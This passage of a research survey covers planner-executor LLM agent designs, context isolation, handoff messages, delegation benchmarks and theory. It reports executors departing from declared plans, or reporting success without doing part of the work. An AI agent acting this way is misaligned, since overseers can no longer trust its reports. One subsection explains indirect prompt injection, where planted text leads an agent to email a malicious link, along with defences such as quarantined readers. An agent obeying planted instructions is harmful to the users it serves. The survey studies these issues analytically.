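*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) takes a similar approach with a 4-billion-parameter orchestrator that directs larger models. The orchestrator first learns to imitate 4,470 successful runs, then trains with reinforcement learning on 3,742 mathematics problems. To select these problems, the researchers had another model attempt each candidate eight times. They discarded any problem it always solved or always failed, because the advantage formula gives no basis for ranking attempts with equal rewards.

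*From Delegation to Coordination* (November 2026) still trains one model for both roles. The model learns to search, combine results, and decide whether to delegate a search or do it itself. Its subagents work in isolated contexts, and a verifier checks whether each report answers the request and is supported by evidence. If a report fails, the subagent must revise it or do more research before the main agent receives it. These checks could in principle give each executor its own reward without the step-by-step reference solutions that CAHL requires.

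## What the planner and the executor must tell each other

Even a well-trained executor starts each job with only the task information the planner wrote down, and the planner then receives only what the executor reports. Isolation therefore shifts much of a task's difficulty to writing these messages. *Handoff loss* is the fall in success when a message omits or distorts information. Isolation improves results only if this loss is smaller than the harm a shared context would have done. In *CoDA*, a one-line sub-task and a name in reply are enough to find a bus station, but work on data or code requires more information in the messages.

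### Forms in place of free text

In *CodeDelegator*, the Delegator and its Coders exchange two kinds of structured message. The Delegator sends a *specification* with three fields: a directive (the goal and constraints in ordinary language), references to the input data, and a return schema that lists the required outputs and the conditions they must meet. The Coder sends back a *result* with a status, references to its outputs, a short summary and, if it failed, a diagnosis.

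Fei and colleagues give an example from a job that analyses competitors' prices for the iPhone 15. One Coder has collected the data, and the next has to clean them.

| Form | Field | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Directive | Remove rows that repeat a product number; fill each missing price from the row above; drop rows without a product number; convert prices to US dollars |
| | Inputs | A table of 847 rows and 12 columns; a list of exchange rates |
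| | Return schema | A clean table with no missing prices or product numbers, and prices in dollars |
| Result | Status | Success |
| | Artifacts | The clean table, 821 rows and 12 columns |
| | Summary | Duplicates removed, missing prices filled, prices converted |
| | Error | None |

The program keeps the table in a workspace that lasts for the whole job, not in either form. It gives the next Coder's Python session the actual object, with a note of its type and shape and a few sample values. Written out as text, the table's 10,164 cells would probably take more than 20,000 tokens, and a model copying them could lose a row or turn the product number 00412 into 412. Each Coder also has its own Python session, so a half-converted price column from a failed attempt disappears with that attempt.

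After each result, the Delegator chooses one of three actions. It can *proceed*, which stores the outputs and moves on to the next sub-task. It can *retry* with a new Coder and a better specification, if the failure seems to come from an ambiguity or a missing detail. Or it can *replan*, if the sub-task itself was a mistake or the retries have run out. Suppose some prices are in Swiss francs and the list has no rate for them. If the Coder reports the missing rate, the Delegator can add a step to look it up. If the diagnosis is only "conversion failed", the Delegator may give another Coder the same problem.

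A reported success gets less attention. Fei and colleagues write that the Delegator assesses every result, but their pseudocode stores any output whose status is "success". This could let errors through in their own example. Once the duplicates are gone, every row is a different product, so filling a missing price from the row above gives one product the price of another. If the two rows are in different currencies, the Coder may also convert a price in yen at the rate for euros. The clean table would still meet every condition in the schema, because a schema can catch an empty cell or a missing column but not a bad instruction that the Coder followed correctly. The summary also omits how many prices the Coder filled in and how many of the 26 lost rows were duplicates.

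When Fei and colleagues replaced the forms and the separate workspaces with messages in ordinary language, the success rate on a tool-use benchmark fell from 38.4% to 33.7%. They removed both at once, so the loss may come from the wording of the messages, passing data as text, or both.

### The same instructions, loaded or delegated

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested more directly when a handoff is worth making. They ran each set of skill packages in two ways, either loading the instructions into the agent's own context or passing the sub-task to a subagent. The tasks came from SkillsBench, a benchmark of 87 long tasks in varied fields, each with its own human-written packages.

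Few of the human-written packages specified their inputs or outputs, so Piriyakulkij and colleagues made a second set. They had an agent based on GPT-5.3 Codex attempt every task three times, collected the successful runs, and had coding agents turn them into step-by-step procedures with explicit inputs and outputs. This worked for 64 of the 87 tasks, and the study reports results on those. The models ranged from a Qwen3.5 with 2 billion parameters to GPT-5.3 Codex and Kimi K2.6.

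With the human-written packages, loading the instructions worked at least as well as delegating for every model. With the new packages, delegating to subagents worked better, and the smaller models gained most. Piriyakulkij and colleagues conclude that delegation helps when a package combines a clear procedure with a clear contract. The contract alone may matter less than this suggests, because the two sets also differ in their content and in how procedural they are. Deleting only the lines about inputs and outputs from the new packages would have isolated the contract's effect.

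The result is also limited because the new packages came from successful runs on the same tasks. Each package therefore already contained a method that worked on its task, divided at points where a short message was enough. Both ways of running the packages had this advantage, so the comparison between them is fair. But a planner facing an unfamiliar task has to find those dividing points itself, which may be the hardest part of delegation. The 23 missing tasks probably include the hardest ones, since a task the agent never solved could not supply a successful run.

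Another test added descriptions of tools the task did not require to the starting context. As the number of these tools grew, accuracy fell less steeply with subagents than without them. This is stronger evidence than the main comparison that isolation protects against clutter, because the test varied the amount of clutter while keeping the packages the same.

Subagents lowered the peak context on more than 80% of tasks for the stronger models. For weaker models the reduction was smaller, and sometimes the peak was higher. Piriyakulkij and colleagues suggest that weak models often gave up early when they worked in one context, which kept that context short. With every model, subagents used substantially more tokens in total and led to more skill calls per task. Some of their advantage may therefore come from doing more work, and testing this would require a comparison with equal token budgets.

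A smaller experiment with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model used a catalogue of packages in which some entries only direct the agent to others. The best setup loaded these directory entries into the main context and used subagents for the packages that did the work. A directory entry has no procedure to carry out and nothing definite to return, so handing one to a subagent gains little.

### Vague tasks and missing constraints

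A planner with a long history can easily write a task that only it could understand. *Organizing Context in a Multi-Agent Harness* (Bengre and Curme, 2026) describes how Deep Agents, LangChain's agent framework, handles delegation. One of its sample tasks is "Update the retry logic based on the timeout issue we identified". The agent that has just traced the fault needs no more detail, but a subagent with a fresh context would have to find the fault again or guess. LangChain's solution is a fork, like those in Claude Code.

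Small executors are especially sensitive to wording. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, described earlier coding tools in which a large model explained an edit and a small model applied it to the file. The small model often made the wrong edit because of the slightest ambiguity in the explanation, according to Cognition passages quoted in *evaluating the hype insights on multi agent system*, a discussion on the Arize community site. A single model now more often decides on the edit and applies it.

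A missing constraint can do more damage than a vague goal, because the executor may not notice that anything is missing. The invented password in the CAHL example is one case. In software, the planner might not mention that a function must keep its name because other programs depend on it. An executor that renames the function could then pass all its own tests and truthfully report success.

One remedy is to check the plan before the executor acts on it. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, added a verifier that looked for missing steps, steps the executor could not carry out, and steps in the wrong order. The planner could revise its plan up to twice. They tested this on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of open-ended tool use, with MiniMax-M2.7 as the executor throughout.

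| Planner | Verifier | Success |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | None | 69.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | GLM-5.1 | 74.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | GPT-5.4 | 83.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | 75.3% |

When a weaker planner verified GPT-5.4's plans, the plans got worse. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a verifier is worth using only if it would have been the better planner. They have it verify rather than plan because reading and criticising a short plan takes fewer tokens than writing one.

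### Results the planner cannot check

An executor's report is usually the planner's only evidence that the work was done well. The report is easier to check if it refers to something outside the message. The subagents in the SkillsBench study had to give the exact path of any file they created, so the main agent could open it. A research executor could return its answer with the source sentence that supports it. This would add perhaps 50 tokens, and the planner would then notice if the source was about the wrong person.

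Cognition's Devin offers a more complete check. A main session can start "managed" sessions, each with a clean context, and read their full records to find out where they got stuck. It can also send them corrections while they work. Isolation otherwise removes the ability to interrupt a sub-task, and these corrections restore some of it.

Reading full records can also undo the isolation. *The Orchestrator's Tax*, an article on Martin Fowler's website, describes a session in which three subagents worked at the same time. The main agent suggested checking on them, and the user agreed. The tool returned one subagent's complete transcript instead of a short progress report, adding tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning and tool output to the main context.

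### Executors that depart from the plan

A model may not follow the plan it receives, even when the plan is clear. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had a model write a plan, then gave the plan to an ordinary ReAct agent based on the same model. A program checked whether the agent carried out the planned steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. The table gives the range across three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B.

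| Benchmark | Kept to the plan, all runs | Plans of 4–5 steps | Plans of 6–7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 22–27% | 37–50% | 5–21% |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 28–45% | 25–39% | 13–31% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 12–25% | 13–26% | 4–16% |
| WebArena (websites) | 42–68% | 59–69% | 40–64% |

These percentages are rough. On a sample of 100 runs, the program's verdicts agreed only modestly with those of two human judges, who agreed no better with each other. An agent may also be right to depart from a plan, because it may find a shorter route or discover that a step is impossible. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek fixed 38.4% of faults with no plan and 36.0% with one, so the plan did not help even as advice.

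Oota and colleagues then built executors in which the program, not the model, controls the order of the steps. They report that DeepSeek's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 48.0% to 55.6% with a version that held the model to one fixed plan, to 84.0% with one that divided the task into sub-goals and delegated them to workers, and to 91.8% with one that tried several plans and picked the best outcome. The last version had the advantage of more attempts. Enforcing the order probably explains a small part of the improvement, and the rest comes from better ways of organising the work.

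An isolated planner that hands out one sub-task at a time has some of this control, because the executor can't skip a sub-task it hasn't received. But the executor can still skip part of one. If the planner asks for a fix and a test, and the executor reports "fixed", the planner may not notice that the executor didn't write the test.

### False and planted statements

Messages can also carry false information from one context to the other. In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, document or email that an agent will read. A single-context agent reads these instructions just before it chooses its next action and may follow them.

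*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends writing the entire plan before any tool runs, so text planted in a tool's output arrives too late to add a step. The data passed between steps can still contain that text. Suppose the plan is to find a company's latest report on the web, summarise it and email the summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the website can put a malicious link in the report, and the agent will email the link to the chief executive while following the plan exactly.

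Planners that read each result before choosing the next sub-task, as in *CoDA* and *CodeDelegator*, have no fixed plan to protect them, so they depend on the executor not to repeat the planted text. Del Rosario and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement in which a "quarantined" model reads the untrusted page and may return only data in a fixed format. A format that allows only a date keeps out an instruction to send files to a stranger, but it still lets through a false date. The planner also doesn't see the original page, where a suspicious address or an obvious advertisement might have made it doubt the date.

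Fresh executors do make it easier to limit the damage, because the program can give each one only the tools for its step. In an example from Del Rosario and colleagues, an agent first calculates a total and then emails it. The executor for the calculation has a calculator but no email tool, so it cannot send anything, whatever it reads.

### Sharing everything or sharing little

In June 2025, Cognition and Anthropic published seemingly opposite advice on multi-agent systems. Walden Yan of Cognition argued against building them. *Context Engineering* (2025) quotes his two principles: agents should share full traces, not just individual messages, and every action contains implicit decisions that can conflict with another agent's.

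Yan's example, which *Cognition / Devin* summarises, is a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One subagent builds the background and another builds the bird. Each does a reasonable job of its own task, but the background looks like Super Mario Bros. and the bird doesn't fit it. Both subagents follow their instructions, but the instructions leave questions of style and movement open, and the subagents settle them differently.

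Copying the original conversation to both subagents would make their choices more alike, but it would not remove the conflict. In a September 2025 session, written up as *why cognition does not use multi agent systems* (2025), Yan said that parallel subagents with the full history still choose different programming interfaces or write the same code twice, because neither has access to what the other is deciding. Yan's argument is therefore about parallel work as well as isolation. A planner can avoid the problem with parallel work by running its executors one after another and passing on the decisions each one made.

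Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent sends subagents to search different parts of a subject at the same time. It reported that the system did 90.2% better than a single agent on its internal evaluation. In passages quoted in *evaluating the hype insights on multi agent system*, it also reported that agents use about 4 times as many tokens as chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. Jiang and colleagues present the 15-fold figure as a comparison with a single agent, but Anthropic was comparing with chats. By these figures, the multi-agent system used nearly four times as many tokens as a typical agent, so the improvement cannot be attributed to isolation alone.

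The two positions conflict less than their headlines suggest, because Anthropic's subagents mostly read and Cognition's mostly write. Two agents that search for different facts rarely interfere with each other. Course slides from UT Austin turn this into a test. Let R be the set of files a task reads and W the set it writes. Tasks A and B can run separately if

W_A ∩ (R_B ∪ W_B) = ∅ and W_B ∩ (R_A ∪ W_A) = ∅

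that is, if neither writes anything that the other reads or writes. A task that rewrites a program's interface and a task that writes tests for it fail the condition, because the second has to read what the first is changing. The slides add that tasks can also depend on a shared rule that is still changing, even if their files differ. The two halves of the Flappy Bird game could be in separate files and pass the test, and they would still not match.

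Cognition and Anthropic have since moved closer in their positions. In April 2026, Cognition (2026) announced that it had built several multi-agent arrangements into Devin. It now says on its blog that "a narrower class works", in which several agents contribute ideas but only one makes changes. ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) lists three arrangements: a separate agent that reviews code, a small model that consults a larger one on hard questions, and a manager that delegates to other agents. Anthropic has become more sparing with specialist subagents, as described earlier.

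Code review is the clearest exception to Yan's original principle of sharing everything. Bengre and Curme recommend a fresh context for reviewers because a reviewer that sees the author's reasoning may repeat the author's mistakes. They also recommend a fresh context for researchers with a self-contained question, but the full conversation for workers continuing a job in progress. How much to share therefore depends on whether the subagent should build on the earlier reasoning or judge it independently.

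### Tokens, delay and cheaper executors

Isolated subagents often repeat work. If the main agent has read ten files and delegates a repair, the subagent may read the same ten files again. Bengre and Curme recommend forks in such cases for the same reason Anthropic does, which is that forks reuse cached text. They publish no measurements. When several research subagents run in parallel, forking would give each one a long history it does not need.

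Starting or rewriting a context also causes a delay, because the provider's servers have no stored calculations to reuse for the new text. *SmoothAgent* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that preparing the new context in the background shortened the wait for the first new token by up to 11.9 times. A planner that only adds short results to the end of its context can keep reusing its stored calculations, so most of this delay in a planner-executor system falls on the new executors.

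Running executors in parallel can more than make up for the delay. The three subagents in *The Orchestrator's Tax* finished in about 12 minutes, while the same work in sequence would have taken about 25. Multi-hop questions don't allow this saving because their searches depend on one another.

The split also allows a cheaper model to do the reading. Jiang and colleagues found that an executor takes in roughly 200 times as many tokens as the planner writes, and typically costs about six times as much. A team with Claude Opus 4.6 as the planner and the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B as the executor solved 80.6% of a set of olympiad mathematics problems at a twelfth of the cost of using Claude in both roles. According to a product manager's announcement quoted by Willison, Anthropic introduced a similar division in Claude Code in October 2025, with a setting in which Sonnet 4.5 plans and the cheaper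 Haiku 4.5 executes.

Using a cheaper model as the executor is not always the best way to save money. Jiang and colleagues tested every combination of a small and a larger Qwen3.5 model on FinanceBench, a set of questions about financial documents.

| | Small executor (4B) | Larger executor (27B) |
|---|---|---|
| **Small planner (4B)** | 28.7% | 60.0% |
| **Larger planner (27B)** | 20.0% | 57.3% |

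Each role's contribution is the average effect of upgrading it with the other role small and with the other role large. This is (31.3 + 37.3)/2 = 34.3 points for the executor and (−8.7 − 2.7)/2 = −5.7 points for the planner. The best team on this benchmark therefore had a small planner and a large executor, the reverse of the usual advice. On MedAgentBench, where the main difficulty is choosing the right query to a medical records system, upgrading the planner added 29.0 points and upgrading the executor only 3.0.

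## When isolation should help in theory

Isolation keeps harmful text out of the planner's context, but it also keeps out information that the planner could have used. An ideal reader would never benefit from this trade, because it could do at least as well with access to everything as with only selected messages. Tran and Kiela (2026) prove this with a short argument from information theory in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, and test it on multi-hop questions. Real models fall short of an ideal reader, so the proof does not rule out that isolation could help them.

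### The argument against splitting

Let Y be the correct answer to a task, C the full context that a single agent would read, and M the messages that reach the planner in a split system. If the executors write M using only what is in C, then M can contain nothing about Y that C does not. In symbols,

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I, the *mutual information*, measures how much one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. This is the *data processing inequality*. Summarising, selecting or rewording a text can lose information about the answer but cannot add any.

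More information does not by itself guarantee fewer mistakes, so Tran and Kiela also compare error rates. Take the best possible rule for answering from M. A reader of C could write the same messages, apply the same rule to them and ignore everything else, which would give exactly the same error rate. It might also have a better rule available. If P_e is the lowest error rate that any reader can achieve, then

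P_e(C) ≤ P_e(M)

In the earlier example, a planner relied on an executor that named the wrong film company 10% of the time. A perfect reader of the documents might correct four in ten of those mistakes and be wrong only 6% of the time. At worst, if the documents held no clue to the mistakes, it would be wrong 10% of the time, like the planner.

The two error rates are equal when the messages preserve everything in C that bears on the answer, so splitting need not do damage even for an ideal reader. The proof rules out a benefit from splitting only if the single agent makes full use of its context and the executors learn nothing the single agent lacks.

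### Ideal and actual readers

A model that used its context perfectly would ignore whatever the current decision does not need, so context pollution would not affect it. An argument that assumes such a model therefore leaves out the one problem that isolation is supposed to solve. Actual models do have this problem. The models that Du and colleagues tested answered worse from a long context than from a short one, even though they could recite the relevant facts from the long context word for word.

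Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, have a useful way of keeping the two matters apart. They write a planner's risk of a wrong decision as

V(H) + e(H)

where H is all the information available to it, V is the lowest risk anyone could achieve with that information, and e is the additional risk from using it badly. Withholding text from a planner can never lower V, but it can lower e. In the film example, a single agent might have V = 6% and e = 8%, for a total of 14%, while an isolated planner has V = 10% and e = 1%, for a total of 11%. The planner has less information and makes fewer mistakes.

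Tran and Kiela accept this point. They represent a model's imperfect reading as a corrupted version of C, and note that their inequality compares M only with the intact C, not with the corrupted version. A split system may therefore do better if the single agent reads badly enough, but how badly has to be measured.

### What executors can add

An executor with a search engine reads documents that were never in the planner's context. Its message then depends on those documents as well as on C, so the data processing inequality no longer applies in its original form.

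This supports isolation less than it might seem to, because a single agent with the same search engine could have run the same searches and would then have had the documents in its context too. If C stands for everything in all the contexts together, the inequality holds again. New information favours a split only when the single agent could not obtain it or could not fit it in its context. For example, twenty executors that each read 100,000 tokens read two million in all, about twice the context window of GPT-6 Astra in Codex.

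Executors may also find all the relevant evidence but fail to report it, because each piece may be useful only in combination with the others. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves that messages can improve an ideal reader's answer only if the agents' private evidence contains information about the correct answer beyond what they all share, and adds that this condition applies to the evidence taken together. Suppose three executors each find one digit, either 0 or 1, and the question is whether the sum is odd. The three digits together determine the answer, but with only one or two of them, odd and even remain equally likely. An executor that kept its digit only if it helped answer the question by itself would discard it, so the planner must know in advance that it needs all three.

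A planner can recover some of what a message leaves out by going back to the source, and the number of checks this takes depends on what the executors chose to report. Ao and colleagues analyse a case in which two providers each have one free slot out of 100, and the planner must find out whether it is the same slot. Each executor may report only one of ten symbols. If both report the first digit of the slot number and the digits match, ten slots remain possible, and the planner may need ten further checks. If one reports the first digit and the other reports the second, only one shared slot remains possible, and two checks are always enough. The messages are equally short and accurate in both cases. An executor that does not know what the others will report cannot tell which digit to send, so the planner has to assign the digits when it writes the sub-tasks.

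### Equal thinking, no tools

Tran and Kiela gave a single agent and several multi-agent systems the same total budget of thinking tokens, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They tested them on FRAMES, a set of multi-hop questions, and on the four-hop questions from MuSiQue. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. The models had no tools, so they answered from memory.

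The main multi-agent system was a *sequential* team. A planner divided the question into steps, a separate model call carried out each step with an equal share of the budget, and an aggregator wrote the final answer. Of the four other designs, debate, in which two agents criticise each other's answers, was the most consistently strong. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four models and both benchmarks.

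| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The single agent was ahead at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which Tran and Kiela set aside because it leaves no room for useful reasoning. The budgets were not really equal there either, because Gemini can exceed the limit. On FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 84 reported thinking tokens as a single agent and 281 as a sequential team. This combination of model and benchmark accounts for about half of the team's average lead at that budget. In another test, on MuSiQue with unlimited thinking, the newest model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.1% alone and 48.9% as a team.

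On 1,175 MuSiQue questions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and a budget of 1,000 tokens, the single agent correctly answered 124 that the team got wrong, and the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. In 23 of the 124, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer, which looks like handoff loss. In the other 101, it never appeared. Tran and Kiela attribute most of these failures to drift, because the team considered about ten people, places and other entities per question, compared with six for the single agent, and lost track of what the question required. Intermediate facts lost between steps may have caused some of the drift.

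The experiment is a weak test of context isolation. It used no tools, so there were no search results or logs to keep out of any agent's context. Each step agent also received the original question, the full plan and every earlier step's output, so only the other agents' private reasoning was hidden from it. Tran and Kiela list tool use among the subjects their study does not cover. Their result is still good evidence that dividing a short reasoning task among several calls has no benefit in itself.

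A second experiment is more relevant to context pollution because the context was deliberately corrupted. Qwen3-30B wrote out its reasoning on MuSiQue with 1,000 thinking tokens, then answered from a corrupted version of that text.

| Change to the model's reasoning | Single agent | Sequential team |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 22.9% |
| 30% of words masked | 23.4% | 22.1% |
| 70% of words masked | 22.0% | 23.1% |
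| 30% of tokens replaced at random | 24.3% | 21.7% |
| 70% of tokens replaced at random | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| 70% of words deleted | 22.9% | 21.5% |
| 10 distractor sentences added | 25.7% | 22.8% |
| 30 distractor sentences added | 25.6% | 23.3% |

Heavy masking and heavy replacement reversed the order and put the team ahead, as the theory allows, though the reversal was small for masking and clearer for replacement. This is possibly because each new call in the team received the question and the plan again in clean text. But an agent's ordinary work contains nothing like reasoning in which random tokens have replaced seven out of ten words.

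The distractors, which were on the right subject but irrelevant to the question, are much more like context pollution. They hardly affected either system and did not reverse their order. Thirty sentences probably come to less than a thousand tokens, a fraction of what one search can return, so we can't tell from this test what would happen with enough distracting text to do harm.

### A model with both costs

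Anchan and Sen argue that the two sides of this debate have proved theorems under different assumptions. Those who favour a single agent assume that its accuracy does not depend on how much is in its context, while those who favour splitting the work between agents often leave out the drawbacks of handoffs. Anchan and Sen's model includes both the effect of context size on accuracy and the drawbacks of handoffs.

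A task is a chain of L steps, all of which must succeed. With c tokens in the context, a step fails with probability ε(c), and its *log-loss* is

g(c) = −ln(1 − ε(c))

For small failure rates this nearly equals the failure rate, but it can be summed across steps. If the log-losses of all the steps total G, the whole task succeeds with probability e^(−G).

A single agent starts with c₀ tokens and adds k at every step, so its context at step t is c₀ + kt. In a split system, a fresh agent takes over after each step with a summary of s tokens, so its context stays at c₀ + s + k. Each takeover also adds a *handoff tax* h, the log-loss from whatever the summary omits or distorts.

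Suppose that log-loss rises with context in a straight line of slope λ. At step t, the single agent's context is k(t − 1) − s tokens longer than a fresh agent's, so it pays an *attention tax* of

λ(k(t − 1) − s)

Adding this up from step 2 to step L, and subtracting the cost of L − 1 handoffs, gives the advantage of the split system:

D(L) = (L − 1)(λkL/2 − λs − h)

The split therefore wins when

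L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

The paper's running example is an agent that checks a ledger, one transaction per step. The instructions take up c₀ = 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds k = 400 tokens, and a summary takes up s = 300. The slope is λ = 0.000005 per token, and the handoff tax is h = 0.02, which lowers the chance of success by about 2% at each handoff. Anchan and Sen chose these values to be plausible and did not measure them. The right-hand side is 2 × 0.0215 / 0.002 = 21.5, so one agent should do better on ledgers of up to 21 transactions, and a chain of fresh agents from 22 onwards.

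Handing over after every transaction is wasteful, however. If each agent handles m steps, the handoff tax per step falls to h/m, but the growing context adds about λkm/2 per step. On a long task, the total is smallest at

m = √(2h / (λk))

which is √20, or about 4.5 steps per agent. The next table works out the chance of a faultless ledger under the same assumptions, with a starting log-loss of 0.002.

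| Transactions | One agent | New agent after each | New agent after every five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.5% | 75.3% | 85.4% |
| 22 | 51.7% | 52.2% | 68.0% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22.2% | 40.8% |
| 100 | less than 0.01% | 4.8% | 16.2% |

If each agent handles five transactions, splitting the task is already better at eight transactions. Where to divide a task can matter more than whether to divide it.

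If the slope is zero, D(L) is negative at every length, which matches Tran and Kiela's conclusion. Halving the slope in the ledger example moves the crossover from 22 steps to 42. As language models get better at reading long contexts, one agent should therefore be the better choice for a wider range of tasks, and a split that was justified last year may no longer be justified.

The formula also explains why multi-hop search is a borderline case. With the slope, summary length and handoff tax from the ledger, the crossover would come at three steps if each search returned 4,000 tokens. If each search returned three documents of 200 tokens, as might happen in *CoDA*'s main experiments, the crossover would come at 15 steps, far more than those questions need. These figures are rough, partly because the slope and the tax are borrowed and because the model describes a relay, in which each agent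 replaces the one before. A planner with executors has two handoffs per sub-task, one in each direction, and the planner's context keeps growing slowly.

Assuming that accuracy falls in a straight line as context grows is also a simplification. If accuracy falls and then levels off, running one step in a fresh context may never gain enough to offset the loss from a handoff, while running several steps does. In one numerical example, agents that each ran one step never beat a single agent doing the whole task, but agents that each ran five steps beat it at every task length of 12 or more.

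### The ledger test

Anchan and Sen then built the ledger task and measured the quantities in the model. Each ledger started with a balance of 50,000 and contained deposits, withdrawals, percentage fees and holds. Some transactions released an earlier hold or reversed an earlier payment and identified that entry only by a code, so the agent needed the amount from up to twelve steps back. Memo text padded each transaction to about 400 tokens. The agent ran on gpt-oss-20b at its lowest reasoning setting.

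Every step of this task depends on what came before, and context length had a far greater effect than in the same researchers' padded-context pilot. The single agent got 2.7% of steps wrong with fewer than 2,000 tokens in its context and 71% wrong with more than 36,000.

To measure the handoff tax, Anchan and Sen had a language model process twelve transactions on each of 100 ledgers. It then processed the next five twice, once in the same conversation and once in a fresh one that started from a note. Not counting fees, it got 5.2% of these steps wrong when it continued and 2.0% wrong when it started from the note. The error rate was lower with the note because the context was shorter. After adjusting for the difference in context length, they estimated a tax of 0.036 per handoff. Under their theoretical model, these measurements imply a crossover at 10 transactions for agents that handle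 five each.

They compared the two arrangements on 100 ledgers at each of three lengths. In the table, "faultless" means that every step except fees was right and every note carried the balance forward correctly.

| Transactions | One agent faultless: predicted | Observed | Split faultless: predicted | Observed | Final balance right: one agent | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% | 49% | 64% |
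| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% | 0% | 10% |

The split system did better than the single agent at all three lengths, as predicted. Only the predictions for the split system test the model, because Anchan and Sen estimated the effect of context from the single-agent runs in the table. Those predictions were off by at most nine points, which is impressive for such a simple model.

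All three lengths are beyond the predicted crossover, so nobody has yet confirmed the theory's other prediction, that the single agent wins on shorter ledgers. The crossover estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range of 6 to 27. The 95% interval for the handoff tax runs from −0.10 to 0.18, so the data are compatible with no tax. The test gives good evidence that a long context hurts performance, but much less evidence about the handoff tax.

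The handoff notes were also likely to lose little useful information, because the researchers knew exactly what a later agent could need and asked for all of it. They told the outgoing agent to record the balance, every open hold and the last twelve transactions, and no reversal reached back more than twelve steps. A developer debugging a large program can't list in advance everything a later agent could need. In Mittal's experiments, models with shortened histories declined faster than models with full ones, which may show what happens when useful information is lost.

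Both systems in the ledger test also used one model in one role, with no planner. A single agent that replaced its own history with the same note would be the same system. Anchan and Sen make this point about context folding, in which an agent removes finished branches from its own context. In their model, the number of agents does not matter in itself.

### A million steps without an error

The handoff tax becomes decisive in very long tasks. With a tax of h at each boundary between steps, a chain of L steps succeeds with probability at most e^(−(L−1)h), however well the agents do their own work. A chain of a million steps therefore needs h to be around a millionth or less to have a reasonable chance of success.

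*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) met this requirement with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. The system made a fresh set of calls to GPT-4.1-mini for each move. Each call received the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the new position.

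The next move in the puzzle does not depend on how the disks reached their position, so the handoff can omit that history without losing anything the next call needs. The puzzle fully satisfies the kind of condition Dietterich set for safely ignoring part of the state, but few real tasks do.

Isolation alone would not have been enough. At one error per thousand moves, the chance of a million correct moves is effectively zero. For every move, Meyerson and colleagues therefore drew several independent answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. If each answer is right with probability p and all wrong answers agree, which is the worst case, the vote picks the right one with probability

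pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

where k is the required lead. With p = 0.999 and k = 3, an error of one in a thousand becomes one in a billion, and the whole run succeeds about 99.9% of the time. The vote covered the new position as well as the move, so it protected the handoff too. The system also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the model was wrong about one time in ten when it wrote at such length. The run finished without a single mistake.

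Short sub-tasks made the voting affordable. Two answers count as the same vote only if they match exactly, and two long sequences of moves seldom do. By the paper's formula, at 99.9% accuracy per move, giving each agent 1,000 moves would multiply the expected cost by about 2.7, and giving each 10,000 moves would multiply it by about 22,000. The experiment combined isolation with voting and did not test voting with a shared context, so it can't show how much each contributed. Meyerson and colleagues found that the error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks, as expected if each call's context stays short.

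The paper also states that its system only executes. The prompt supplied both the strategy and the division into steps. In a planner-executor system, the planner has to produce both, and voting cannot help much if most of the sampled plans divide the task in the same bad way.

### Extra samples and extra thinking

A split system usually makes more model calls than a single agent, and more calls improve results even without any division of labour. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a way to separate these effects. Extra computation can go into more samples (independent attempts followed by a vote), more thinking (a longer line of work that reads only its own earlier output) or more agents (one line of work reading another's output). A planner that reads its executors' results counts as "more agents". By these definitions, the sequential team in Tran and Kiela's experiment is one agent thinking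 for longer. Excluding that team changes the average difference between their multi-agent systems and the single agent from −0.7 points to +0.2.

A split system can be credited with a gain only if it beats a baseline that used at least as much of a stated resource, such as total tokens, money, time or tool calls. A baseline that used no more of that resource and did at least as well rules out a gain, and any other result is inconclusive.

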